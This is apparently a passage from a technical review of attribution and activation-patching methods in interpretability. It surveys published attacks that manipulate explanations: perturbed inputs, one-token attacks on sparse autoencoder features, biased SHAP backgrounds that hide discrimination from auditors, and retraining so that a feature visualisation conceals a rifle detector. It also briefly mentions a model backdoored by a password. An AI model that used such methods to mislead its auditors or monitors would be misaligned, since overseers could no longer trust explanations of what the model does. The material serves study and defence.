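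It also suggests a check that takes little compute: repeating the search for several unrelated targets in the same layer. If the search keeps returning similar pairs, their high scores probably reflect those sentences more than any one component. Exact patching on a single pair would not reveal this, because in the example above it confirms both scores.

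## Attributions that have been manipulated on purpose

A pair search can exploit an attribution method's errors without anyone intending it. Since 2017, researchers have also used optimisers to produce misleading explanations on purpose, usually to warn people who rely on explanations in audits or medicine. As in a pair search, they choose the explanation first, then optimise the explained input, the reference data or the model itself until the method produces it. Most of these experiments manipulate scores for input features, such as pixels or table columns, so whether a result carries over to components inside a language model depends on how the manipulation works.

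### Changing the explained input

The early experiments used image classifiers. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, look for a small change δ to an image x that solves

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i and the predicted class unchanged

Here I(x) is the map of pixel scores and D measures how much the map has changed. One version of D increases when the pixels with the most credit lose some of it, and another increases when the map's centre of mass moves. A targeted version increases with the credit in a region chosen in advance. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the targeted attack moved the credit to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

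Adding random noise of 8 intensity levels per pixel to 512 ImageNet photographs left an average overlap of less than 30% between the 1,000 top pixels before and after the change. Optimised changes of the same size disrupted the attributions far more. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three attribution methods to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and reproduced an entire map of their choosing. If t is the map they want, they search for an image z that minimises

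‖h(z) − t‖² + γ‖f(z) − f(x)‖²

where h(z) is the attribution map of z, f is the network's full output, and γ sets the price of changing that output. The search starts from the original image x and takes a few thousand small gradient steps. In one example, a picture of a dog gets the map that belongs to a picture of a cat. They attacked six attribution methods, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, the output typically moved by about 0.001, and the altered images looked almost the same as the originals.

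Both groups ran into the problem of vanishing second derivatives in ReLU networks. They replaced ReLU during the search with a smooth approximation called softplus,

softplus(u) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βu))

which approaches ReLU as β grows. They then tested the finished image on the original network. The same trick would help a pair search with the earlier example M = ReLU(a + b − 1), with a at 0.3 and b at 0.2. With softplus and β = 5, the slope with respect to a is 0.08 instead of 0, and it grows at a rate of 0.35 as b rises. The optimiser can now find its way to the region where the target gets credit.

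### Why small changes can move a map so far

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the effect to nonlinearity combined with a large number of inputs. If the metric is M = q(w · x), where w is a list of weights and q is a curved function, then a change δ to the input alters every pixel's slope by the same proportion, which to first order is (w · δ) × q″/q′. If each entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, w · δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For n equal weights whose squares add up to 1, that sum is √n, which is 10 for 100 inputs and about 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image. Changes too small to see in any one pixel can therefore add up to a large change in the gradient.

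Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric account. All the images that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. An attack that keeps the output fixed moves along this surface, so the gradient can change direction only if the surface bends. For a softplus network they prove that

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × distance ≤ βC × distance

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature near the two points, C depends on the weights, and the distance runs along the surface. Two images can look alike and still be far apart by this measure if the surface is strongly folded.

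The bound also suggests a defence, because it shrinks as β decreases. One can compute the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus with a small β, around 1, and still use the original network for predictions. This recovered the original maps for all six methods. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed method, but with much less success. Ghorbani and colleagues had only suggested defences, such as making the inputs discrete or training the network to be less nonlinear.

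They also point out that the map is still accurate after the attack, because the network's sensitivity really is different at the new image. A component's attribution score contains the same kind of gradient, so an edit to the clean sentence that barely affects the output could change the score a great deal. The experiments do not establish this for text, where a search has to swap whole tokens and can't spread a tiny change over thousands of coordinates.

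### One-token attacks on sparse autoencoder features

Later work brought such attacks to language models. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, replace or append a single token and measure which features become active or inactive. One objective is to change the whole set of active features, moving it either away from the original set or towards that of an unrelated text. Another is to switch one chosen feature on or off. Whether a feature is on or off provides no useful gradient, so their version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses a smooth objective to propose tokens and then picks among them by the feature's rank.

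In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a single token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text's features and cut the overlap with the original text's to between 20% and 30%. The search could flip more than 60% of the individual features selected for the test, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. These figures average over every position in the prompt, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better. The search consistently failed on the features with the lowest activation on the original text, many of which probably never activate on anything.

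Li and colleagues then checked whether the attack had changed the model's representation or only the autoencoder's encoding of it. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to detect one broad property per dataset, such as whether a prompt is harmful. After the attack, the classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The activations therefore kept their broad meaning, but they may have changed in ways that a classifier for one property can't detect.

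Replacing a word with a synonym changed about 30% of the active features but flipped none of the individually selected ones. Flipping those took tokens found by an optimiser. A search for the smallest edit that turns a feature off may therefore return an arbitrary token unrelated to what the feature represents. Li and colleagues test no defence, but suggest using their attacks to identify and filter out unstable features. They manipulate activations rather than attribution scores, but the two are nearly equivalent for a pair search with a fixed clean input.

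### Changing the reference data

An attacker can also leave the explained input alone and change what the method compares it with. Dombrowski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that shows the effect clearly. Researchers added a constant to every input and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it. The network's outputs stayed the same, but some attribution maps changed. Suppose the model is 2x and the input is 1. Changing the input to 4 and the model to 2x − 6 keeps the output at 2. Integrated gradients with a reference point of 0 scores the original input at 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 and the shifted one at 2 × (4 − 0) = 8. If the reference point also shifts, from 0 to 3, the score stays at 2. Attribution patching on a contrastive pair avoids this problem because a constant added to an activation on both inputs cancels in the difference.

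The closest precedent for steering a score through the contrast input is an attack on SHAP, a popular attribution method. SHAP explains a prediction f(x) by replacing features of x with those of a reference point z. Each feature's score is its average effect across the different combinations of features already replaced, and the scores add up to f(x) − f(z). In practice, users average these scores over many reference points, called the background. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone can choose the background to hide discrimination without changing the model.

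In one imagined case, a company's model treats two groups differently, such as women and men applying for a loan. An auditor wants to know how much of the gap comes from the model's direct use of gender. The auditor can measure this with SHAP by using one group as the inputs and the other as the background, because the scores then add up to the difference between the groups' average outputs. For privacy reasons, the auditor sees the model's outputs for everyone but receives full records for only a sample of each group. The company draws the input sample honestly but manipulates the background sample.

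For a fixed first sample, each possible reference person j contributes a number φⱼ, the average score that gender would get with that person as the only reference. The score for a large background sample is then close to Σⱼ ωⱼφⱼ, where ωⱼ is the probability of drawing person j. Honest sampling gives everyone the same probability. The company instead chooses the probabilities that minimise

s Σⱼ ωⱼφⱼ + λW

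Here s is the sign of the honest score, so minimising the first term pushes the score towards zero. W is the Wasserstein distance between the honest and manipulated distributions of model outputs, the least total movement that turns one into the other. A large λ keeps the two distributions close. The problem reduces to the standard problem of sending goods through a network at the lowest cost, which is solvable in polynomial time.

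An invented example with four reference people shows why the manipulation is hard to notice:

| Reference person | Model output | Score for gender (φ) | Honest probability | Manipulated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.30 | 25% | 0% |
| B | 0.8 | −0.05 | 25% | 50% |
| C | 0.4 | −0.20 | 25% | 0% |
| D | 0.4 | −0.05 | 25% | 50% |

Gender's score is −0.15 without manipulation and −0.05 with it. In both cases, half the outputs are 0.8 and half are 0.4, so W is zero. If the other group's average output is 0.3, the scores of all features still add up to −0.3, because the credit that gender loses goes to other features. A completeness check therefore doesn't detect the manipulation.

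The auditor tests whether the company drew its samples at random. For each group, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the outputs on the company's sample with those on a sample the auditor draws, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A Wald test also compares the outputs on the company's sample with those for the whole group. Because there are four tests in all, the auditor divides the 5% significance level by four and raises an alarm if any p-value falls below 1.25%. On honest samples, the false alarm rate was between 3.8% and 5.0%.

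The company can run the same tests. It tries a range of values for λ, draws 100 samples for each, and counts how many the tests would flag. It then keeps the probabilities that give the smallest score while the share of flagged samples stays below a limit, which is 10% in one search that Laberge and colleagues illustrate. The attack therefore avoids detection partly because the company chose the probabilities to pass these tests. The tests compare only outputs, but an auditor with all the records could also compare the features, or could draw the background sample personally.

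Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on models for four real datasets, with samples of 200. The median attack reduced the sensitive feature's score by about 90% on two of the datasets and about 50% on the other two, and the auditor consistently failed to detect the fraud. In one example on census data, gender went from the most negative score to sixth place. The auditor consistently detected an earlier method, which altered the reference records with a genetic algorithm. Drawing honest samples repeatedly and keeping the most favourable one was also much less effective, since an average over 200 people varies about 14 times less than the score for a single person. Laberge and colleagues offer no technical fix and advise auditors to be sceptical.

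A pair search is easier to manipulate in this way because its contrast input is a reference sample of size one. With no averaging, even trying contrasts at random can produce an extreme score. Holding the change in output fixed offers little protection, because the attack on SHAP works while the total attribution stays almost the same. Researchers can adapt the auditor's test by drawing many random contrasts that meet the same constraints and reporting where the chosen contrast's score ranks among theirs. In a language model, this would show how unusual the pair's score is, but not whether the component matters.

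### Changing the model

Someone who controls a model's training can make its explanations misleading on ordinary inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why this can be done without changing the model's predictions. Real data usually occupies a thin surface in the space of possible inputs. The model's outputs on the data determine its slopes along that surface, but its slopes in perpendicular directions can be anything. For example, if two features are always equal in the data, x₁ + x₂ and 11x₁ − 9x₂ give the same output for every real input, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (11, −9). The paper's manipulations concern input features, but the argument also applies to activations inside a network, which likewise fill only part of the space available to them.

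A later attack uses the same freedom against feature visualisation, the image version of activation maximisation. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, retrain a model so that the search ends at a picture of their choice. The search normally starts from noise and climbs the gradient. Along the route from likely starting points to the chosen picture t, they train the unit's gradient at each point q to equal γ(t − q), which always points at t. With a step size of ε, every step then shrinks the remaining distance by a factor of 1 − εγ. A second term in the loss keeps the layer's activations on real images close to what they were:

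loss = α × (change in activations on real images) + (1 − α) × (error in the gradients along the route)

In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they made the visualisation of the "wolf spider" unit resemble a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. At α = 0.64, the model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Lowering α put more weight on the manipulation and reduced accuracy much further, to 66.6% at α = 0.4. At very low values, the visualisation no longer resembled the target.

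The most worrying example is a weapon detector deliberately trained to label assault rifles as harmless. The visualisation of its rifle feature originally showed a rifle, which would have exposed the problem. After the attack, it showed a penguin. The feature still detected rifles perfectly, and the model still recognised 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before. The defence is to look at the real images that activate the feature most. Of the images in the top 100 before or after the attack, 84% were in both sets, and none of the top 100 showed a penguin.

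This attack changes the result of a search but leaves attribution scores alone. However, a pair search also uses gradient ascent, and if it starts from random tokens, it passes through text unlike anything in normal use. The model's behaviour on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that its gradients on such text are informative. Selecting pairs from a dataset avoids such text, so it is a useful check on an optimised pair even when nobody has tampered with the model.

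### Optimising the test of an explanation

Researchers often judge a map of pixel scores by insertion. They start from a blank image, add pixels in order of score, and record the probability of the predicted class after each addition. The average probability is the insertion score, and a high one supposedly means that the map identified what the model relies on. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised this score directly without changing the model's weights. Their method adjusts nested masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image to raise the predicted class's logit, with a penalty when a mask's area differs from its target.

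The resulting maps had the highest insertion scores in the study, but they were fragmented and noisy. To test whether the masks revealed evidence or created it, Zhang and McMillan ran the method on a completely black image, which had no content to support any class, and targeted each class except the one the model already predicted. The masks could draw patterns by blending the black with a second uniform colour. Five convolutional networks then predicted the target class for 92.8% to 100% of targets, and a vision transformer did so for 99.5%.

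They also tested whether the high scores on real images depended on the usual computation. For each image, they removed the channels that most supported the original prediction, one at a time, until its probability halved. They then measured insertion again without those channels. If the map shows what the model normally uses, most of the score should disappear. Zhang and McMillan call it pathway rerouting when the optimised image reaches the same answer through other channels.

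Their remedy, ClipGrad, filters the gradient during the optimisation. Its strictest form, value matching, blocks any update that would push an activation further from its value on the original image. The table shows some results for VGG16, one of the convolutional networks.

| Optimisation | Insertion score | Share of score left without the supporting channels | Black-image success |
|---|---|---|---|
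| No filter | 0.729 | 79% | 94.7% |
| Value matching | 0.512 | 36% | 0.1% |
| A looser, one-sided filter | 0.557 | 42% | 95.2% |

Established attribution methods kept 36–42% of their score in the channel test, and removing the same number of random channels barely affected any method. The looser filter therefore looks normal on that test but fails on black images, which is a good reason to use more than one check.

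All of this work is on image classifiers, and Zhang and McMillan did not try activation patching. The mechanism is still relevant to pair searches, since an optimiser that can change the input freely may activate a route that the model rarely uses. A text search could borrow the filter by penalising edits that move activations far from their values on the clean sentence. The penalty would have to exempt the target component and whatever feeds it, or the target would get no credit.

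### What completeness cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how well an attribution method's mathematical properties can prevent misleading scores. The theorem covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

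The theorem also assumes that the comparison data includes values of the feature outside that neighbourhood, as a black image or a distant reference point usually does. It further assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

Under these conditions, take any two different ways the output could respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising or falling. No test based only on the attribution scores can guarantee a better result than guessing at telling them apart. Formally, if sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model, then

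specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing already achieves equality in this bound. For any local behaviour and any attribution score, the proof constructs a model that has both. Consider a model with one feature, an input of 1 and a reference point of 0. The function f(x) = 2x rises everywhere. Another function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 2.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1 to reach 2 at x = 1. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), so both functions get a score of 2, although near the input the first is rising and the second is falling.

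The theorem means that a positive score doesn't prove that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't prove that the output ignores the feature. It covers the worst case, so it doesn't show whether such mistakes are common in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets and found that integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

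The theorem does not apply to linear models, where attribution methods generally recover the right answer, or to the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes. It also doesn't limit anyone who can run the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a meaningful sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It argues for scoring groups of features instead.

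For component scores, one can treat a layer's activations as the features and the rest of the network as the model. Integrated gradients along a straight line between the two sets of activations is then complete and linear, so the theorem applies if the later layers could be any of a rich enough class of functions. The theorem does not cover attribution patching or EAP-IG, because they do not guarantee completeness, but this does not make them more reliable. The theorem concerns small changes around the clean input, whereas a contrastive pair is used to measure the effect of the whole change from one input to the other. In the example with two functions, the score of 2 correctly measures that effect for both, but it does not show that slightly increasing the component's activation would raise the metric. One can check that by running the model with the activation slightly increased.

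## From one pair to a claim about the component

Suppose a search finds a pair with a high attribution score, and exact patching confirms that the effect is large. Two of the four steps from the score to a general claim still need evidence. When the model runs normally, the component may not play the role that patching suggests. Even if it does, it may not play that role on other inputs.

### One pair or typical inputs

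A component could have a patching effect of 4 logits on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Its average effect would be 0.0004 logits, which would put it near the bottom of any ranking by averages. There is a pair on which this component matters, even though it doesn't matter on typical inputs. A search can establish only that such a pair exists. Because the search selects the pair for its large effect, the result is almost no evidence of how common such pairs are.

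The first claim may be too easy to satisfy. A language model accepts so many inputs that a long enough search might find a large effect for almost any component. How serious this problem is depends on the constraints on the input pairs. A large effect between two unrelated strings may mean little, but probably far fewer components have a large effect between two ordinary sentences that differ by one word.

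Sometimes the first claim is the one an investigator wants. Some of the models in ContextBench answer science questions incorrectly when the prompt contains a password. A head that detects the password might do nothing on any other prompt, yet it is the head an investigator would most want to find. Random testing would probably miss it. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the password, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including one, and it takes about 30,000 prompts to raise that chance to 95%. When a behaviour is rare but serious, one confirmed example is valuable, much as one reproducible crash is enough to show that a program has a bug. Finding out how often the behaviour occurs requires a separate measurement.

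### Holding other things fixed

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes type causality, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, as in "David's smoking caused David's cancer". A claim about one input pair is a claim of actual causality. The simplest test for actual causality is the but-for test used in law, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Activation patching on one pair is a but-for test in which the activation from the contrast input replaces the original one.

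The test can fail even when the cause is obvious. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle instead, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Halpern gets round this by allowing other facts to stay fixed. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. Both X = x and the outcome occurred.
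2. There is another value x' and a set W of other variables such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x' while everything in W kept its actual value.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The variables in W, their values and x' together form a witness. In the example, one can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle:

| Change | Held fixed | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle |
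|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy doesn't throw | Nothing | No | Yes | Shatters |
| Suzy doesn't throw | Billy's rock doesn't hit | No | No | Stays whole |
| Billy doesn't throw | Nothing | Yes | No | Shatters |

Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. Billy's is not, because the bottle would still break without his throw, whichever facts about what actually happened we hold fixed.

The second condition is itself an existence claim, because it requires only some alternative value and some set W. For a fixed clean input, a pair search looks for the alternative value, and ordinary patching leaves W empty. The outcome has to be a definite event, such as the model preferring "Mary" to "John", and not just any change in the metric.

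In GPT-2 small, the backup heads that take over from disabled name mover heads play a part like Billy's. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, took their title from the Hydra effect, an earlier name for this kind of self-repair. They define the effect of a component given a set of witnesses as

M(x) − M(x with the component at its value on x' and the witnesses at their values on x)

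The witnesses are downstream components that are held fixed so they can't compensate for the patch. With this order of subtraction, a component that supports the clean answer has a positive effect. The method averages over many random choices of witnesses because one rarely knows in advance which components to hold fixed.

Without witnesses, the backup heads scored 0.74 as a group and the primary name movers 0.14. With witnesses, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A pair search based on ordinary patching would therefore tend to miss pairs that reveal what a primary head does. The story is an imperfect match, because patching the backups alone had a substantial effect, whereas Billy's throw made no difference to the bottle.

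### How much freedom is too much

If one may hold anything fixed at any value, almost everything becomes a cause. Earlier versions of the definition, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, let other variables take values they never had. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Those versions do not count the two votes for B as causes of A's victory, but they do if there is also a third candidate who receives no votes. This is because they let one suppose that eight of A's supporters had chosen the third candidate, making the count 9 to 2 to 8. If one of B's voters had then also chosen the third candidate, A would have tied instead of winning.

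The newer definition avoids this result by allowing only actual values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also hold witnesses at the values they have on the starting input. But actual values can still be misleading. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If we hold fixed that the train was not on the left-hand track and suppose the engineer had left the switch alone, the train is on neither track and never arrives. Flipping the switch therefore counts as a cause of the train's arrival.

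If Billy's throw is taken as given, the two stories have the same equations. In both, one action opens one route and closes another, and either route is enough to produce the outcome. Halpern separates such cases by excluding witnesses that describe a world less normal than the actual one, such as a world where a train disappears at a switch. There is no comparable common sense about which situations are normal for attention heads. A head that copies the answer and has a backup can get the same score as a head that only decides which of two equivalent heads will do the copying. Telling them apart requires knowing what each head reads and writes.

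Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the description includes. If lightning and a dropped match are each enough to burn down a forest, the newer definition counts them as a cause only together, not individually. If we add a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning", lightning becomes a cause by itself, but the match does not. Similarly, dividing a network into neurons instead of heads changes what we can hold fixed, and therefore what counts as a cause.

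Witnesses have so far been of limited help in finding circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' JuntaLearner ranks attention heads by patching sets of them. They tried it with none, half or all of the eligible witnesses held fixed, and judged each circuit by how well it does the task alone, how much its removal damages the task, and how much more its removal damages that task than others. Holding all the witnesses fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B it improved the third score and lowered the other two. These tests may underrate witnesses, because they let the remaining heads compensate freely, which the witnesses had prevented during training.

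Patching sets of heads was more clearly useful. Starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones improved all three scores on every model, compared with patching one head at a time throughout. When a set contains both a head and its backup, patching it reveals their joint effect without holding anything fixed. However, this is less useful for a pair search because the single number for the set does not show how much of the effect comes from the target.

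### Patched states that do not occur naturally

A patch combines one component's activation on x' with everything else on x, and that combination may never occur on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric argument. If a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of a state at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of a state at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates can leave the natural region for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. They also found that three common kinds of intervention in trained networks each produced a distribution of states that differed from the natural one.

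Some departures are harmless because later layers are insensitive to the direction in which the state has moved, or because the state stays on the same side of every boundary that matters. Grant and colleagues contrast these with pernicious departures, which activate hidden pathways. These pathways are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs of that kind but affect the output after the intervention.

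A hidden pathway can give a component a large exact effect. Suppose activations a and c are equal on every real input, and the metric includes the term 10 × ReLU(a − c), which is then always zero when the model runs normally. Patching a from 0 to 1 while c stays at 0 raises the metric by 10. The measurement is correct, but the third step of the inference fails because this pathway is never active in normal use. A search for large effects would tend to select such a pair.

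Grant and colleagues build a small network that classifies inputs as A or B. Three ReLU units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. The intervention adds the average difference between the two classes to examples of B.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example of A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second example of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either example of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
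| First example of B, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second example of B, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention turns both examples of B into A, as we would expect if the difference captured how the network tells the classes apart. But the first conversion works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural example. In an extended version of the network, the same altered state gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others, so an intervention can look successful in one context and have side effects that appear only in another.

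Patching can be defended on the grounds that every experiment that changes one thing at a time creates unusual conditions. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway is no objection to a claim only that changing a component would change the output, but it is a serious objection to a claim about how the model produces its ordinary output. They have no reliable way to tell harmful departures from ordinary conditions from harmless ones, and consider any departure potentially harmful if later layers respond to it.

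### How models represent optimised prompts

The inputs may also be unusual. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*) used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find gibberish prompts that make a model produce nearly the same continuations as a given natural prompt. They did this for 17 open models of up to about 3 billion parameters and for a small model they trained on children's stories. In the two models whose training data they could check, the optimised prompts relied more on rare tokens than the natural ones did.

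Simple classifiers could distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, using only a few dimensions of the model's activations. Similar classifiers did little better than chance at distinguishing natural prompts from randomly generated ones, so the difference doesn't seem to be simply that optimised prompts are gibberish. In the instruction-tuned models, predictions read from the early layers were similar for both prompts in a pair, then diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. A component in the middle of the network could therefore behave differently on an optimised prompt even when the final output is nearly the same.

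It is less clear whether models process optimised prompts by a separate mechanism. If they did, removing the dimensions that distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones should damage the optimised prompts more. But when Melamed and colleagues set those dimensions to zero, the damage was about equal for both kinds of prompt in most layers. An earlier study by Kervadec and colleagues found that optimised prompts tend to trigger distinct pathways in two OPT models. Together, these results show that models represent optimised prompts differently, but not that they process them by a different mechanism.

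All these prompts came from a search for prompts that match the output of natural text. A search for high attribution doesn't optimize for that match, so its prompts could be further from normal processing. This is much less of a concern for two fluent sentences that differ by one word, although patching between them can still create an unnatural state.

### Is a dormant direction an illusion?

A longer-running dispute concerns patches that change one direction in an activation and leave the rest unchanged. It matters here because a sparse autoencoder feature is also a direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can have an effect even when the activation as a whole has none.

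Their argument combines two directions. The activation differs between the two inputs along the first, but nothing later in the network reads it, so they call it disconnected. Changes along the second would affect the output, but the activation doesn't differ along it, so they call it dormant. Write the activation as a pair of numbers, one for each direction, with (−1, 0) on the clean input and (1, 0) on the contrast input. Let the metric be four times the second number. Patching along a direction halfway between the two moves both numbers by 1:

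| What one patches | Activation afterwards | Change in metric |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The disconnected direction | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The dormant direction | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction halfway between them | (0, 1) | 4 |
| The direction perpendicular to that one | (0, −1) | −4 |

Attribution patching also gives the halfway direction a score of 4. The metric is linear, so the score is exact, and the first two steps of the inference hold. But replacing the whole activation doesn't change the output.

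The hidden layer of an MLP block has many disconnected directions, because it is usually much wider than the residual stream the block writes to. Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. Patching along the direction DAS found in one MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%.

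Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the word "illusion" in a 2024 reply. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that the reply would count confirmed cases as evidence of latent causal structure. The last two rows of the table show how one might defend that reading. The halfway direction and its perpendicular both differ between the inputs and affect the output, but their effects of 4 and −4 cancel. On this view, the patch reveals one of two real influences by removing the other. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. They doubt that models contain so many cancelling pairs, because their results suggest that such a pair would exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

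Tanyel and Ayvaz ask how large the effect is rather than what to call it. They prove that when the gradient estimate is accurate, the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts separately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect selects such parts. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, the typical DAS score was two to three times that of patching the whole state. Training DAS to match the effect of patching the whole state, instead of to maximize the effect, removed most of the excess.

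They also looked at 4,630 places in six models where patching the whole state had no clearly positive effect. DAS produced a clearly positive effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the change caused by replacing the entire input. But a direction isn't necessarily wrong just because patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that they checked by other means and consider faithful to the model's computation. Patching it lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

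The third step of the inference concerns what the component contributes when the model runs normally. An influence that is always cancelled contributes nothing to the output, so it matters little here whether a dormant direction is called an illusion or latent structure. Someone who wants to know how the model could be steered may reasonably care more about the latent structure. A pair search keeps the direction fixed and varies the inputs, so the results for DAS don't carry over directly. But the search also rewards large effects, so it could find a pair on which the rest of the layer cancels most of the target's effect.

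### Particular to one task, or shared by many

Even if the component contributes on the found pair, the fourth step requires that it play the same role on similar inputs. Calling that role "tracking the repeated name", for instance, also implies that the component isn't needed for everything. Li and Subramani tested both properties, consistency and specificity, on six tasks and five models, with 1,000 examples per task. They took the top 10% of units by attribution score for each example and defined a task's circuit as the units that appeared in this group for at least half the examples. They measured consistency as the share of an example's top units that belong to the task's circuit. For specificity, they removed the circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

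| Unit, scored with EAP-IG | Median consistency | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The same heads and MLP blocks recur from example to example, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neurons are more specific to a task but recur less consistently. Sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tested in one model, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

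This is partly because tasks share general-purpose units. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 units appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the three attention heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Even removing units found in only one of two tasks' circuits usually hurt performance on other tasks as much as on their own. Addition was the exception, but removing its exclusive units still eliminated 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks, compared with 95% on addition.

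The likely mistake depends on the size of the target. If the method credits an MLP block with a role in subject–verb agreement on the basis of one pair, the model may need that block for almost any sentence. A neuron's role may instead be so specific to the pair that it doesn't recur in the next sentence about the same subject.

The work on JuntaLearner also shows that a large effect is weak evidence of specificity. On Qwen3-1.7B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by EAP-IG and patched the highest-ranked ones. On four of five tasks, this damaged the target task about as much as the best methods did. But on three of the five, it damaged the other tasks more on average than the target. EAP-IG also ranked the same heads near the top for different tasks more often than exact patching did.

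### The same head with different inputs

Low consistency may be noise, but it may also mean that the model solves one task in several ways. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect object prompt that a model completed correctly. Their 3,000 prompts combined 15 wordings with two orders for the names. Their method identifies which earlier components write the signals that make an attention head attend where it does, without a contrast input or patching.

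No single circuit for the task was found in any of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups based on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma 2 2B, they grouped only weakly by either.

One of GPT-2 small's name mover heads copies the remaining name in both families, but very different signals guide it. When the remaining name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the end of the sentence, so the name mover attends to "Kelly". When the remaining name comes first, the model relies on more general signals about position and repeated structure. These descriptions of the signals came from an automated pipeline that uses a language model. They are less certain than the split into families,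 because only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical test.

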